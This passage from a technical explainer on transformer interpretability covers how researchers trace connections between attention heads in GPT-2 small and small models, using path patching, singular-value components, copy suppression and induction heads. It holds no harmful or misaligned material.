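| Name movers, keys | 10 (48%) | 14 (27%) | 13 (19%) | 14 (46%) |
| S-inhibition, values | – | **2 (96%)** | **1 (95%)** | 10 (21%) |
| Induction, keys | – | 21 (3%) | 8 (10%) | **3 (98%)** |

All the known connections rank near the top in the correct branch. S-inhibition heads, for instance, rank first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. The full results also contain a connection that Wang and colleagues did not claim. Duplicate token heads always appeared among the inputs to the induction heads' queries, with a median rank of 1. Only an intervention could show whether the induction heads depend on this connection. UNPACK also cannot show which branch matters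 most to a head, because step 2 always gives each branch a third of the credit.

### The matched-prompt control

The table leaves out layer 0 because its heads receive a lot of credit on every prompt. Chen and colleagues suspected that these heads act like a bias term, adding something the later heads always receive. To test this, they used the ABC prompts, which Wang and colleagues had made by replacing the names in each IOI sentence with three unrelated ones. No name is repeated, so nothing needs inhibiting. These are some heads' shares of the credit, with all three branches combined:

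| Connection | IOI prompts | ABC prompts |
|---|---|---|
| L8H6 to the name movers | 1.46% | 0.60% |
| L3H0 to the S-inhibition heads | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| L5H5 to the S-inhibition heads | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| L4H11 to the induction heads | 2.92% | 0.46% |
| L0H8 to the name movers | 13.26% | 13.61% |
| L0H1 to the name movers | 13.09% | 16.71% |

The drop in a head's contribution when the repeated name is gone is a better sign that its connection serves the task than the size of the contribution. On the IOI prompts alone, L0H8 contributes nine times as much to the name movers as L8H6, and three heads in layer 1 also contribute more than L8H6. Without the repeated name, L8H6's share falls by 59%, while the shares of those three fall by 13% to 38% and L0H8's hardly changes.

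The control can also miss a relevant contribution. L0H1 is one of Wang and colleagues' duplicate token heads, yet its share rises when there is no duplicate. On most text it attends mainly to the current token, so it may make a large contribution unrelated to duplicates that hides a smaller, related one. Not every task allows the matched prompt that the control needs. Chen and colleagues also studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model has to continue with a later year. They had no matched version without the task, so they could not separate bias-like contributions from the rest.

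### Path patching

A contribution may be large and specific to the task without being necessary, since the later head might do the same thing without it. Path patching tests this by replacing what one component sends to another. As an example, take L8H10, an S-inhibition head, and the queries of the three name movers, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. With an IOI sentence and its ABC counterpart, the procedure is:

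1. Run the model on the ABC sentence and save L8H10's output at END.
2. Run it on the IOI sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the IOI sentence again, but insert L8H10's output from step 1 and hold all other heads at their outputs from step 2. Save the name movers' queries at END.
4. Run it on the IOI sentence once more and insert the queries from step 3. Let everything else compute normally, including the name movers' attention and all later layers.
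5. Compare the logit difference with its normal value, and average the change over many pairs of sentences.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 prevents L8H10's altered output from reaching the name movers through another head. Step 4 changes only the name movers' queries in an otherwise normal run, so any change in the logits must come from those queries. Saving and inserting the keys or values at the relevant positions tests those inputs instead.

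Wang and colleagues did this for every head that could feed the name movers. L8H10 was one of four heads whose patching significantly reduced the logit difference, along with L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to S1 and less to IO, which is why the four are called S-inhibition heads. It helps to record the later head's attention as well as the logits, because other heads may compensate before the change reaches the output. To judge whether an effect is large, one can compare it with the effect of replacing the name movers' whole query with its value on the ABC sentence, which measures how much all earlier components together contribute through the query.

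A composition weight covers only the direct route between two heads, whereas in Wang and colleagues' version of path patching, L8H10's altered output can also pass through the MLPs between it and the name movers. To test the direct route alone, one can skip step 3 and compute the name mover's query from x − u + u′, where x is the stream it normally reads, u is L8H10's normal output and u′ is its output on the ABC sentence. If this has little effect but the full procedure has a large one, most of the effect passes through the MLPs.

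### Finding out what the connection carries

The choice of replacement sentence determines which information the patch removes. The ABC sentences remove everything that depends on a name being repeated. To find out which information about the repeated name the S-inhibition heads use, Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads from sentences that gave a different signal about S1's position. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using sentences with a different subject in the same position lowered it by less than 8% as much. So these earlier heads mainly pass on the name's position rather than its identity.

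L8H10 also shows that the input with a large composition weight can differ from the input that matters on a task. It ranks in the top five for incoming query connections on the projection kernel, Yamagiwa and colleagues' measure of overlap between heads. But when Wang and colleagues patched the inputs to the S-inhibition heads, which include L8H10, the values mattered most and the queries had no significant direct effect.

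L8H10's query connections may still be useful despite this result. Patching from a matched sentence cannot detect a signal that is the same in both sentences, such as one indicating that a name comes next. Patching from a sentence that ends differently would test this. The connections may also matter only on other kinds of text.

### Cutting one branch at a time

When no matched sentence is available, one can remove the earlier head's output u from a single branch. For example, the later head can compute its queries from x − u while its keys and values still use x. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) does this for each branch of a model with two layers of one head each, no MLPs or layer normalisation, and an eight-dimensional residual stream. Its inputs reduce the IOI task to three names between two markers, with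 one name occurring twice. Given "John Mary John", the model has to answer "Mary". With six possible names there are 60 such sequences, and the model was trained on all of them.

Adhikari subtracted the first layer's output from the input to one of the second head's three matrices at a time:

| Branch cut | Fall in accuracy | Sequences lost out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | about 100% | 60 |
| Values | 93.33% | 56 |
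| Keys | 26.67% | 16 |

The second head clearly depends on the first, mostly through its queries and values. The paper's abstract describes the composition as mainly through "query-key interactions", which fits these figures poorly, since cutting the keys did the least harm. The three figures add up to far more than 100% because some sequences need more than one branch, so they are not shares of a total.

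Lost information alone would not explain a fall of 100%. A model that knew the two names but could not tell which one was repeated would still be right about half the time. With the queries cut, this model is wrong on every sequence, so the cut must be pushing it towards the wrong name. Subtracting the output replaces it with zero in that branch, which has the same drawback as zeroing a whole head. Replacing it with its mean, or with the output for the same names in the other order, would help show how much of the damage comes from missing information.

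The model has one head per layer, so it has only one connection between heads to test. In GPT-2 small, subtracting a whole layer's output would cut up to 12 connections at once, so one would subtract a single head's output instead. A task also might not require composition. Adhikari also trained a model with two heads in a single layer, where no head can feed another, and it solved all 60 sequences.

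### Splitting a connection into components

The composition score treats everything the earlier head can write as a single quantity. For query composition from head a to head b, the two matrices are OV_a and QK_b, and the general form is

CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. Merullo and colleagues first tried this score on connections in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had already found by intervention. The results were mostly noise. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

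Merullo and colleagues then split each matrix into parts using the singular value decomposition. For a head with 64-number values, this writes OV as a sum of 64 components:

OV = s₀ u₀v₀ᵀ + s₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + … + s₆₃ u₆₃v₆₃ᵀ

Component k reads the stream along the direction v_k and writes along the direction u_k, with a strength set by its singular value s_k. The components are ordered by singular value. Their write directions are at right angles to each other, as are their read directions. Each component has its own composition score, which for query composition is ‖QK_bᵀ u_k‖ / ‖QK_b‖. The singular value cancels, so the score depends only on how well head b reads the direction u_k, not on how strongly head a writes along it.

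A strong connection may barely raise the score for a whole matrix, because the squared score is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by s_k². Suppose 63 components have a score of 0.04 and one has a score of 0.20. If all the singular values are equal, the score for the whole matrix is 0.047, compared with 0.040 without the strong component.

In GPT-2 small, component 2 of L8H6 composed with L9H9's queries far more than the head's other 63 components did. Its score was 5 standard deviations above the average, whereas the highest of 64 normally distributed scores would typically be only 2 or 3 above. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each, and L3H0 composed with the S-inhibition heads' values mainly through two components.

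To test whether L9H9 uses these components, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of an S-inhibition head to zero, rebuilt that head's matrices and ran the edited model on IOI sentences. They measured the inhibition score, L9H9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1, which is normally about 0.7. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally reduced the inhibition score by 0.05 to 0.10, or 7% to 14%. This is a substantial effect for a single component, since there are four S-inhibition heads with 64 components each.

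Comparing such scores with the effects of intervention shows that they can mislead in both directions:

| Connection | Component scores | Effect of intervening on IOI sentences |
|---|---|---|
| L8H6 to L9H9's queries | One component stands out | Removing it clearly lowers the inhibition score |
| L7H3 to L9H9's queries | One component stands out | Removing it alone has little effect |
| L8H3 to L9H9's queries | One component has the highest score of any head | Removing it changes the inhibition score by less than 0.01 |
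| L4H11 to L5H5's keys | No component stands out | Path patching has a significant effect |

Merullo and colleagues examined only one case of key composition, L4H11, so it's unclear whether key connections in general lack dominant components. L4H11's connection may lack one because of what its signal has to convey. An S-inhibition head can indicate which of two names to avoid with a single number, but a previous-token head has to pass on which of thousands of tokens came before. That probably takes many directions, in which case no single component would stand out. If this is right, the component scores will tend to find connections that carry simple signals and miss those that copy words.

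Even a dominant component carries only part of the connection. When Merullo and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring component of each S-inhibition head and removed the other 63, the inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only the component with the largest singular value, the score fell to 0.04. The component these heads write most strongly is therefore not the one L9H9 uses to avoid the repeated name.

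### Controlling the later head through one component

A stronger test is to set the signal by hand and see whether the later head responds as predicted. Merullo and colleagues replaced L8H10's entire output with a multiple of the direction that its component 1 writes, so L8H10's own attention had no influence. They used 200 IOI sentences, half with IO as the first name and half with S first. Turning the component down made L9H9 avoid the first name, and turning it up made L9H9 avoid the second, whatever the names were. Random heads and other components did not have the same effect. This supports the claim that L9H9 gets the position to avoid from L8H10.

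Changing the stream along a single direction can affect the output through a route the model does not normally use, a known problem that makes the direction look more important than it is. To avoid this, Merullo and colleagues exchanged the S-inhibition signal between closely matched IOI sentences, so that every inserted value was one the model produces itself. On average this removed 97.5% of the logit difference, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. They cite an earlier baseline that scored −8% and 0% on these measures, and a direction optimised for this purpose that scored 111.5% and 45.1%. Components taken from the weights alone therefore come fairly close to the best direction found by training.

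The same components also affect a task with more than two choices, in which one sentence lists several objects, a second repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. GPT-2 small was right 64% of the time with three objects. When Merullo and colleagues set three of the S-inhibition components to values suited to the position of the correct answer, accuracy rose to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with four. The improvement shrank as the lists grew longer, apparently because the positions of many objects lie close together in such a small space.

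### Components inside the later head

Merullo and colleagues divided up what the earlier head writes. The later head's QK circuit also has components, and a task may use only some of them. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, search for these by training. They decompose the QK and OV matrices of every head, and the input and output matrices of every MLP, after adding the biases to each matrix as an extra row or column. Each component k then gets a mask m_k between 0 and 1. In an OV or MLP matrix, the component receives the input

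m_k x + (1 − m_k) x′,

where x comes from the normal prompt and x′ from a matched one with a different answer. A mask of 0 therefore makes the component respond to the wrong prompt instead of removing it. In a QK matrix the mask simply scales the component down, because mixing two prompts within one softmax would make the attention scores hard to interpret.

Training adjusts the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original while making the sum of the masks as small as possible. On the IOI task and two others, a small set of components closely reproduced the model's behaviour. According to Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, a single name mover contains several overlapping functions along different directions, though they found some of the directions hard to interpret.

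This suggests a more precise way to measure an incoming connection. One can find the components of the later head's QK circuit that the task requires, then multiply the earlier head's actual output by those components alone. A large total contribution might go mostly into components that the task does not use. One can narrow path patching in the same way, by replacing only the part of the signal that the required components read.

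The method depends on singular directions being the right units, but this is not guaranteed. The decomposition orders directions by size, not by function. If two singular values are equal, any rotation of the two directions fits the matrix equally well, so a function can lie partly along each of them. The lack of a dominant component is therefore only weak evidence against a connection. Patching the earlier head's whole output does not require choosing directions, and for L4H11 and L5H5 it revealed an effect that did not appear in the component scores.

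## Checking the role on ordinary text

Path patching can show that the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads when GPT-2 small completes an IOI sentence. But such sentences are rare in ordinary text, and on other text these heads may do something broader, something unrelated, or nothing. A claim about what a head does in general therefore needs a test on text chosen without the claim in mind.

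### Turning a role claim into a test

The test works best on a large sample that resembles the model's training data:

1. At every position, measure how much the head matters, for example by removing its direct contribution to the logits and recording how far the prediction changes.
2. Sort the positions by this effect and draw random examples both from the top of the list and from the rest of it.
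3. Write the role claim as conditions that a program can check: when the head should act, which token it should attend to, and which logits should rise or fall.
4. Count how often the conditions hold in each sample.
5. Remove everything the head does except the claimed behaviour, and calculate how much of its effect remains.

The examples with large effects show whether the claim covers the cases where the head matters most, and those with small effects show whether the head is inactive when the claim implies it should be. Suppose the claimed conditions for the head to act hold at 80% of the positions with large effects. They predict fairly well when the head acts if they hold at only 5% of the positions with small effects, but they predict almost nothing if they hold at 70% of those positions. Constructed prompts can't replace this check, because a rule that holds in 98% of them, as one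 did for Luger and colleagues' place-name head, may fit ordinary text much less well.

### Copy suppression in L10H7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, checked L10H7, one of GPT-2 small's negative name movers, in this way. They conclude that its main role is to stop the model from repeating earlier words too readily. On the text "All's fair in love and", it works as follows:

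1. By layer 10, earlier components have raised the logit of "love" at "and", because "love" has already occurred.
2. L10H7 forms its query from the stream at "and", which now contains this prediction, and attends to the earlier "love".
3. Its OV circuit lowers the logit of the token it attends to. "Love" becomes less likely and the correct word, "war", more likely.

Step 2 is a case of Q-composition. The token "and" has no special link to "love", so L10H7 attends from "and" to "love" because of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream.

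To see how often this happens, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of positions where removing L10H7 raised the loss most, which account for half of the head's benefit to the model. They counted a position as copy suppression if one token met three conditions:

- It occurred earlier in the passage and was among the ten most likely next tokens just before L10H7. They found these predictions with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream partway through the model by the unembedding.
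- It was one of the two tokens that L10H7 attended to most.
- It was one of the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

This was true of 80% of the sample. For example, in a text about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", L10H7 lowers the logit of "Adobe" just before "passwords". The 80% figure does not cover the remaining 95% of positions, which account for the other half of the head's benefit. McDougall and colleagues also say they cannot explain precisely when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is.

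The weights fit this account for most of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues passed every token through the first MLP, L10H7's OV circuit and the unembedding. For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of about 50,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "their". When L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on a token in real text, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.2% of the time.

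For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to imitate a stream that predicts this token. The keys were the first MLP's outputs for every token. The predicted token received the highest score in 95.7% of cases. The match was much weaker when they also took the queries from the first MLP's output, which tested whether the head attends to copies of the current token. This difference shows that the head doesn't just match similar vectors, which was a possible explanation because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. L10H7 therefore attends to the token that the model is about to predict.

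### What the 76.9% is a percentage of

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. The head writes a vector from each source token. They kept that vector only if the source token was among the 5% of tokens in the passage that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and replaced the other vectors with their means. They then reduced each remaining vector to the part that lowers the source token's own logit.

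They measured the damage by the KL divergence between the normal prediction and the new one, Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i), where p_i is the normal probability of token i and q_i its probability after the change. This is zero if the two predictions are identical. The share explained is

1 − D_keep / D_remove,

where D_keep is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains, and D_remove is the average when the head's whole direct contribution is replaced with its mean. If D_remove were 0.020 and D_keep 0.005, the share would be 75%. For L10H7 it was 76.9%.

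This figure is not a percentage of tokens or of the head's total influence. It leaves out any effect that L10H7 has through later components, although McDougall and colleagues found that most of its effect on the loss is direct. They also report results for weaker and stronger restrictions and for other measures:

| Restriction on L10H7 | Measure | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both source tokens and output restricted | KL divergence | 76.9% |
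| Only output restricted | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only source tokens restricted | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restricted | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restricted | Average size of the change in loss, ignoring its sign | 45% |
| Attention recalculated from the predicted tokens alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | KL divergence | 61% |

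The figure based on average change in loss is high partly because increases at some tokens cancel decreases at others. This cancellation is considerable because L10H7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better. The 45% figure is calculated in a way that doesn't let increases and decreases cancel.

Much of the gap between 45% and 76.9% may arise because, for small changes to the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, while the loss changes in proportion to it. If the restricted head's errors in the logits are half as large as the errors from removing the head, the KL measure gives 75% explained and the loss measure only 50%. McDougall and colleagues point to another cause. Their ablation does not preserve changes to the logits of correct but very unlikely tokens, and these changes affect the loss but hardly affect the KL divergence.

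The 76.9% also needs a baseline other than zero. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, L10H7 had the highest share, but many others exceeded 50%. One likely reason is that KL divergence depends mostly on high-probability tokens, and the test keeps what a head writes about just those tokens. The gap between L10H7 and the other heads is therefore better evidence for copy suppression than the 76.9% alone.

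Restricting the source tokens does little harm partly because it leaves the head's attention weights unchanged, so it does not test whether the model's predictions determine those weights. McDougall and colleagues tested this by recalculating each attention score from the part of the stream that lies along the token's unembedding vector, which explained only 25%. One reason is that L10H7 also suppresses related forms of a word, such as "prison" after "prisons". Including these forms, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised the share to 61%. Something else in the query also matters, but McDougall and colleagues do not know what it represents. On IOI sentences, it comes from L9H6 and L9H9, the same name movers that write the prediction.

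### Why such heads look harmful on narrow tasks

On IOI sentences, the negative name movers L10H7 and L11H10 lower the logit of the correct name. Olsson and colleagues had found heads that do the opposite of induction, lowering the logit of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Copying gives the right answer on both IOI and induction tasks, so suppressing it hurts performance. On ordinary text, where copying often predicts the wrong word, the same behaviour reduces the average loss.

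McDougall and colleagues compared heads from several models and found that those that suppressed names on IOI sentences also tended to suppress the correct token on repeated random tokens. L10H7 scored highest on both measures. Random tokens contain no indirect objects, so its role cannot be specific to names. Copy suppression also explains why L10H7 has a moderately high induction score. On a repeated sequence, induction heads predict the next token, and L10H7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that token, as an induction head would.

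The same mechanism accounts for some of the self-repair on IOI sentences. If the name movers no longer predict the name, L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the layer 9 name movers to these two heads.

A head that suppresses copying can also seem to favour facts over false statements. For example, it could lower the logit of "Rome" when a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks where it is. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies* (Campregher) examined heads that promote factual answers in such conflicts. Strengthening these heads could also suppress correct facts, which suggests that they suppress copying in general rather than targeting falsehoods.

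Heads with large incoming weights can also have effects on ordinary text that their role on a narrow task would not predict. L8H10 has strong incoming query connections and acts as an S-inhibition head on IOI sentences. McDougall and colleagues found that, on OpenWebText, its direct contribution makes the model noticeably less confident. This contribution makes most individual predictions slightly worse but lowers the average loss.

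### Heads with several roles

Copy suppression is one rule that applies to many kinds of text, but a head can also follow several rules that have little in common. Luger and colleagues describe an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three:

- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break. With help from heads in the layer before, which count characters, it computes the width of the line.
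- In a long word that the tokenizer splits, it attends from the later token to the earlier one, for instance from "ability" to "interpret".
- In a year, it attends from the last three digits to the "1".

Luger and colleagues first noticed these behaviours in the attention patterns. To check whether the head's activations also differ between the behaviours, they collected its queries, keys and outputs at the pairs of tokens where it wrote most. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The queries, keys and outputs each formed separate clusters for years, split words and line breaks. Luger and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because a direction with a lot of variation may have no effect on attention. They have not done the stronger test, which would be to construct three heads, one for each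 behaviour, and show that together they reproduce the original.

Most of the examples examined fitted one of the three descriptions, but only the sweep from 1000 to 1999 revealed that the head stops attending strongly for years after 1986. Only 13 of the thousand years are exceptions, but ordinary text probably mentions them far more often than most of the others, so a random sample of years would understate how often the description fails on ordinary text.

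The queries, keys and outputs of the answer-selection head from the same model each formed one continuous cloud rather than separate clusters. This could mean that the head has a single role or that its roles differ in ways the analysis does not reveal. Luger and colleagues therefore compared features. In the residual stream, the feature for "correct answer" points in a different direction from features that mark relevant content in other kinds of text, but the head's key matrix maps them close together, so the head treats them as similar. In the same comparison for a year feature in the line-width head, the nearest features were all about years. These results support a single, very general role for the answer-selection head, but they are based on a handful of examples.

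A head can even change roles within one prompt. This happens in a four-layer attention-only transformer trained on English and Python. Python functions often have a docstring, a description in which each argument has its own line beginning with ":param". If a function's arguments are "load", "size" and "files", and the docstring has covered the first two, the model should predict "files" after the third "param". L1H4 contributes to this prediction in two places:

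- At the comma after "size" in the function's definition, it attends to "size", as a previous-token head would.
- At the third "param", it attends to the "size" that followed the second "param", as an induction head would.

Later heads match the two signals to find the argument that comes after "size" in the definition.

Short prompts confirm that L1H4's behaviour depends on the current token. Each prompt consists of a start marker, some token X, three random words and X again. At the second X, an induction head should attend to the first random word, and a previous-token head should attend to the third. If X is "param", L1H4 behaves like an induction head. If X is a comma, it attends mainly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. If X is a word such as "lemon", it attends to the start marker and is apparently inactive. The surrounding text also matters. When X is a comma, replacing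 the third random word with an equals sign makes L1H4 behave like an induction head.

The standard scores would probably miss such a head. Most random tokens resemble "lemon" more than "param", so L1H4 would be inactive at most positions in a repeated random sequence. The two roles also make its incoming connections harder to interpret. When L1H4 acts as an induction head, a signal from L0H4 makes it attend more to the most recent argument in the docstring. Swapping L0H4's attention patterns at the two arguments reverses this effect. A large incoming weight may therefore matter for only one of a head's roles, and a test has to include text where the head plays that role.

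### A survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to estimate how common heads with several roles are. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a vector as the sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. For GPT-2 small, they trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of that layer's 12 heads, taken before W_O and joined into a vector of 768 numbers. Each feature therefore has 12 parts of 64 numbers, one part for each head. The length of a part indicates roughly how strongly that head writes the feature.

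For every head, an annotator examined the ten features with the longest parts, using passages where each feature was active, and judged whether they had something in common:

| Judgement | Heads |
|---|---|
| All ten features related | 14 |
| All related except one or two | 8 |
| Two clear groups | 4 |
| Other | 118 |

By this standard, 130 of the 144 heads (90%) have more than one role. The annotator mostly did not know which heads earlier work had described, but the results often agree with that work. All ten features for L4H11 suggested a previous-token head, eight of the ten for L3H0 involved duplicate tokens, and those for L9H9 mainly involved copying, usually of names. L7H9 is an S-inhibition head on IOI sentences, but eight of its ten features unexpectedly involved phrases of reasoning and justification, such as "we believe" and "just because".

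The 90% depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features for L5H10 respond to the subject of a passage and raise the logits of words related to it. The annotator counted several roles because the subjects are unrelated, but it could equally be one general role. The annotator also spent little time on each head, and the length of a part doesn't always match the share of the feature that the head supplies. Ten features are also too few to rule out further roles. The 14 heads with one apparent role are therefore only candidates for having a single role. Unrelated features are somewhat stronger evidence that a head has several.

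Further tests supported two of the findings. The features suggested that L10H2, which Wang and colleagues classed as a backup name mover, copies numbers and completes web addresses. Zeroing each head in layer 10 in turn showed that L10H2 mattered far more than the others for both tasks.

L5H1 and L5H5 have nearly equal induction scores on repeated random tokens, but their features suggested that L5H1 acts mainly when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, whereas one is enough for L5H5. To check this, the researchers altered longer matches from ordinary text so that only one token still matched. L5H1's average attention to the induction target fell from about 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's remained near 0.45. Repeating a whole block of random tokens cannot reveal this difference because almost every position in the second copy follows a long match.

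### Functions spread over several heads

The survey treats the head as the unit and counts its roles. But a single function may also be spread over several heads, and then no description of one head will capture it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and tried to find its units without assuming that they are heads.

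Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes one. Training favours decompositions in which only a few components are necessary for any given token. Removing any combination of the others should leave the output unchanged, even if the combination is chosen to change it as much as possible. The query matrices of all the heads in a layer form one large matrix, and the key matrices form another, so a component can belong to one head or to several.

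No query or key component was confined to a single head, and most had some weight in every head of their layer. Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence that the computation is distributed, because weights can be present without doing anything useful. The result was also somewhat expected, because the training objective doesn't reward a component for staying within one head, so nothing in particular pushes small weights in the other heads to exactly zero.

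The evidence for attention to the previous token is stronger. L1H1 is the clearest previous-token head in layer 1, but other heads in that layer also attend to recent tokens. In several heads, one query component and one key component, both necessary at over 96% of positions, interact most strongly over short distances. Removing this query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query component did not. Comparing the heads' OV circuits suggests that they mostly read different parts of the residual stream, so they seem to carry different information even though they attend similarly.

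L1H1 gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The same query component also interacts with a key component that responds to punctuation and line breaks, which leads L1H1 and most other heads in the layer to attend to those tokens at various distances. Calling L1H1 a previous-token head therefore leaves out this second behavior, as well as the other heads that share its main function. Similarly, if an earlier head writes in a direction that one of these components reads, it may affect several heads at once, and the head with the largest incoming weight may be only the most visible of them.

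Other components are much closer to being part of one head. The web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes a query component that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and makes the model attend back to "it" or "there". Nearly all of its weight is in L1H3 and L1H5, and most of the attention it produces is in L1H3, so describing it as mainly a function of L1H3 would leave out little.

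The decomposition is also approximate. Keeping only the components that the method marks as necessary raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold. The original model had about the same loss after 8% to 12% of its training. A long enough search also finds combinations of components marked as unnecessary whose removal ruins the predictions.

Results from other models are mixed. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied Goodfire's method to single weight matrices from larger models, then tested whether a language model could tell which of five examples did not belong to a component. Accuracy was 20% for Gemma-2-2B and 22% for Qwen-3-8B, where guessing would give 20%. The paper's own method, which ties each component to features in the residual stream, reached 62% and 57%.

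When Cao and colleagues applied their method to all the matrices in GPT-2 small, they could still recognise the heads from the IOI circuit. In L5H5, they found a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to tokens after names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. Components of L3H0 and L5H5 were among the strongest inputs to L8H6's values, the route that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching. These components add detail to the head-level account without replacing it.

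Another reason to treat the head as a unit is that each head has its own softmax, so a component can influence attention only by competing with everything else that contributes to that head's scores. A query component spread over six heads therefore acts through six separate attention patterns. A head can still be treated as a unit if it has several roles. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can write in many directions, so later components can distinguish its roles from its output alone. Later components need other neurons to distinguish the roles of a single neuron, because it writes in only one direction.

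Luger and colleagues suspect that some attention functions are spread across heads but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. This does not necessarily contradict Bushnaq and colleagues' results, because Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to understand in any one head and becomes clear only across several. A group of heads that all attend to recent tokens does not qualify, because each head shows the pattern on its own. A claim about one head in such a group can still be accurate if it names the other heads that share the function, and ablating them together would show how much the model depends on that function.

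## Two heads followed from weight to role

Elhage and colleagues used large composition scores to find the induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model, and several kinds of evidence then supported the same account of what those heads do. In GPT-2 small, L4H7 has the largest incoming value score of any head on the projection kernel, which measures how much two heads' weight subspaces overlap, regardless of the size of the weights. The role of L4H7 is still unknown.

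### From a large key connection to an induction head

Elhage and colleagues calculated composition scores between every first-layer head and every second-layer head, separately for queries, keys and values, and subtracted the typical score of random matrices of the same shape. Most heads scored below this random level. The clear exceptions were connections through keys from one first-layer head to several second-layer heads.

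They then looked at where these heads attend in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two places back. The second-layer heads often attend to an earlier copy of the token that comes next. For example, at the first piece of a later "Dursley", a head attends to the second piece of an earlier "Dursley" and raises that second piece's logit. Elhage and colleagues point out that one well-known paragraph is weak evidence, but the pattern suggested a mechanism.

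Suppose the text is a start marker followed by A B C A. Call the first-layer head p and the second-layer head h.

1. At B, p attends to the previous token and writes information about A to the residual stream.
2. At the second A, h forms its query from the current token, which is A.
3. The key at B now contains a trace of A, so it matches the query, and h attends to B.
4. The OV circuit of h raises the logit of B.

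To put invented numbers on this, let p give 0.9 of its attention to the previous token and 0.1 to the current one. Let a full match add 5 to h's attention score, and let the start marker have a score of 2 by default. At the second A, h then attends as follows:

| | Start | A | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of A that p has written there | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Score | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
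| Attention | 0.073 | 0.016 | 0.885 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

If the last token were D instead of A, no earlier token would match and the start marker would get 0.61 of the attention. If a match subtracted 5 instead of adding 5, B would get only 0.001, but the composition score would be the same.

The example also shows how gradient-based methods can miss the connection. An attention weight A changes at a rate of A(1 − A) with respect to its score. This rate is 0.25 for a weight of 0.5, about 0.10 for the weight on B, and 0.01 for a weight of 0.99. Elhage and colleagues warn that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, the small gradient can make the key look unimportant and hide the contribution of the token before B.

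### Testing the proposed mechanism

Elhage and colleagues tested the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The second-layer heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, so this behavior cannot depend on familiar phrases.

This result shows where the heads attend but not how they find the right position, because a second mechanism would produce the same pattern. If the residual stream contains position embeddings, an earlier head can find the first A and copy its position to the second A. The later head can then look one place further on, using query composition rather than key composition. This mechanism is ruled out in Elhage and colleagues' models, which keep position information out of the stream, but it remains possible in GPT-2 small.

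The table that combines h's QK circuit with p's OV circuit provided evidence about the keys. For every induction head, this table's eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, which indicates matching. The eigenvalues of the head's OV table were also overwhelmingly positive, which indicates copying.

Elhage and colleagues ask whether this reasoning is circular, because they had picked these heads for their large key composition and the matching table contains the same product of matrices. They reply that a large composition score gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. They also did not use the heads' OV circuits to choose them, so the choice gave no reason to expect copying.

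The reply is more convincing for matching than for copying. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied, so it isn't very surprising that a few selected heads in the two-layer model do too. Positive matching is a more specific prediction, and it agrees with the heads' behaviour on random tokens, which is evidence that did not come from analysing the weights.

Such heads probably do more than implement the simple mechanism. Elhage and colleagues note that other two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that some induction heads can match more than one preceding token.

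### Checking for value composition

The composition scores suggested that value composition was negligible in this model, but many small contributions could still add up. Elhage and colleagues measured the total effect by running the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
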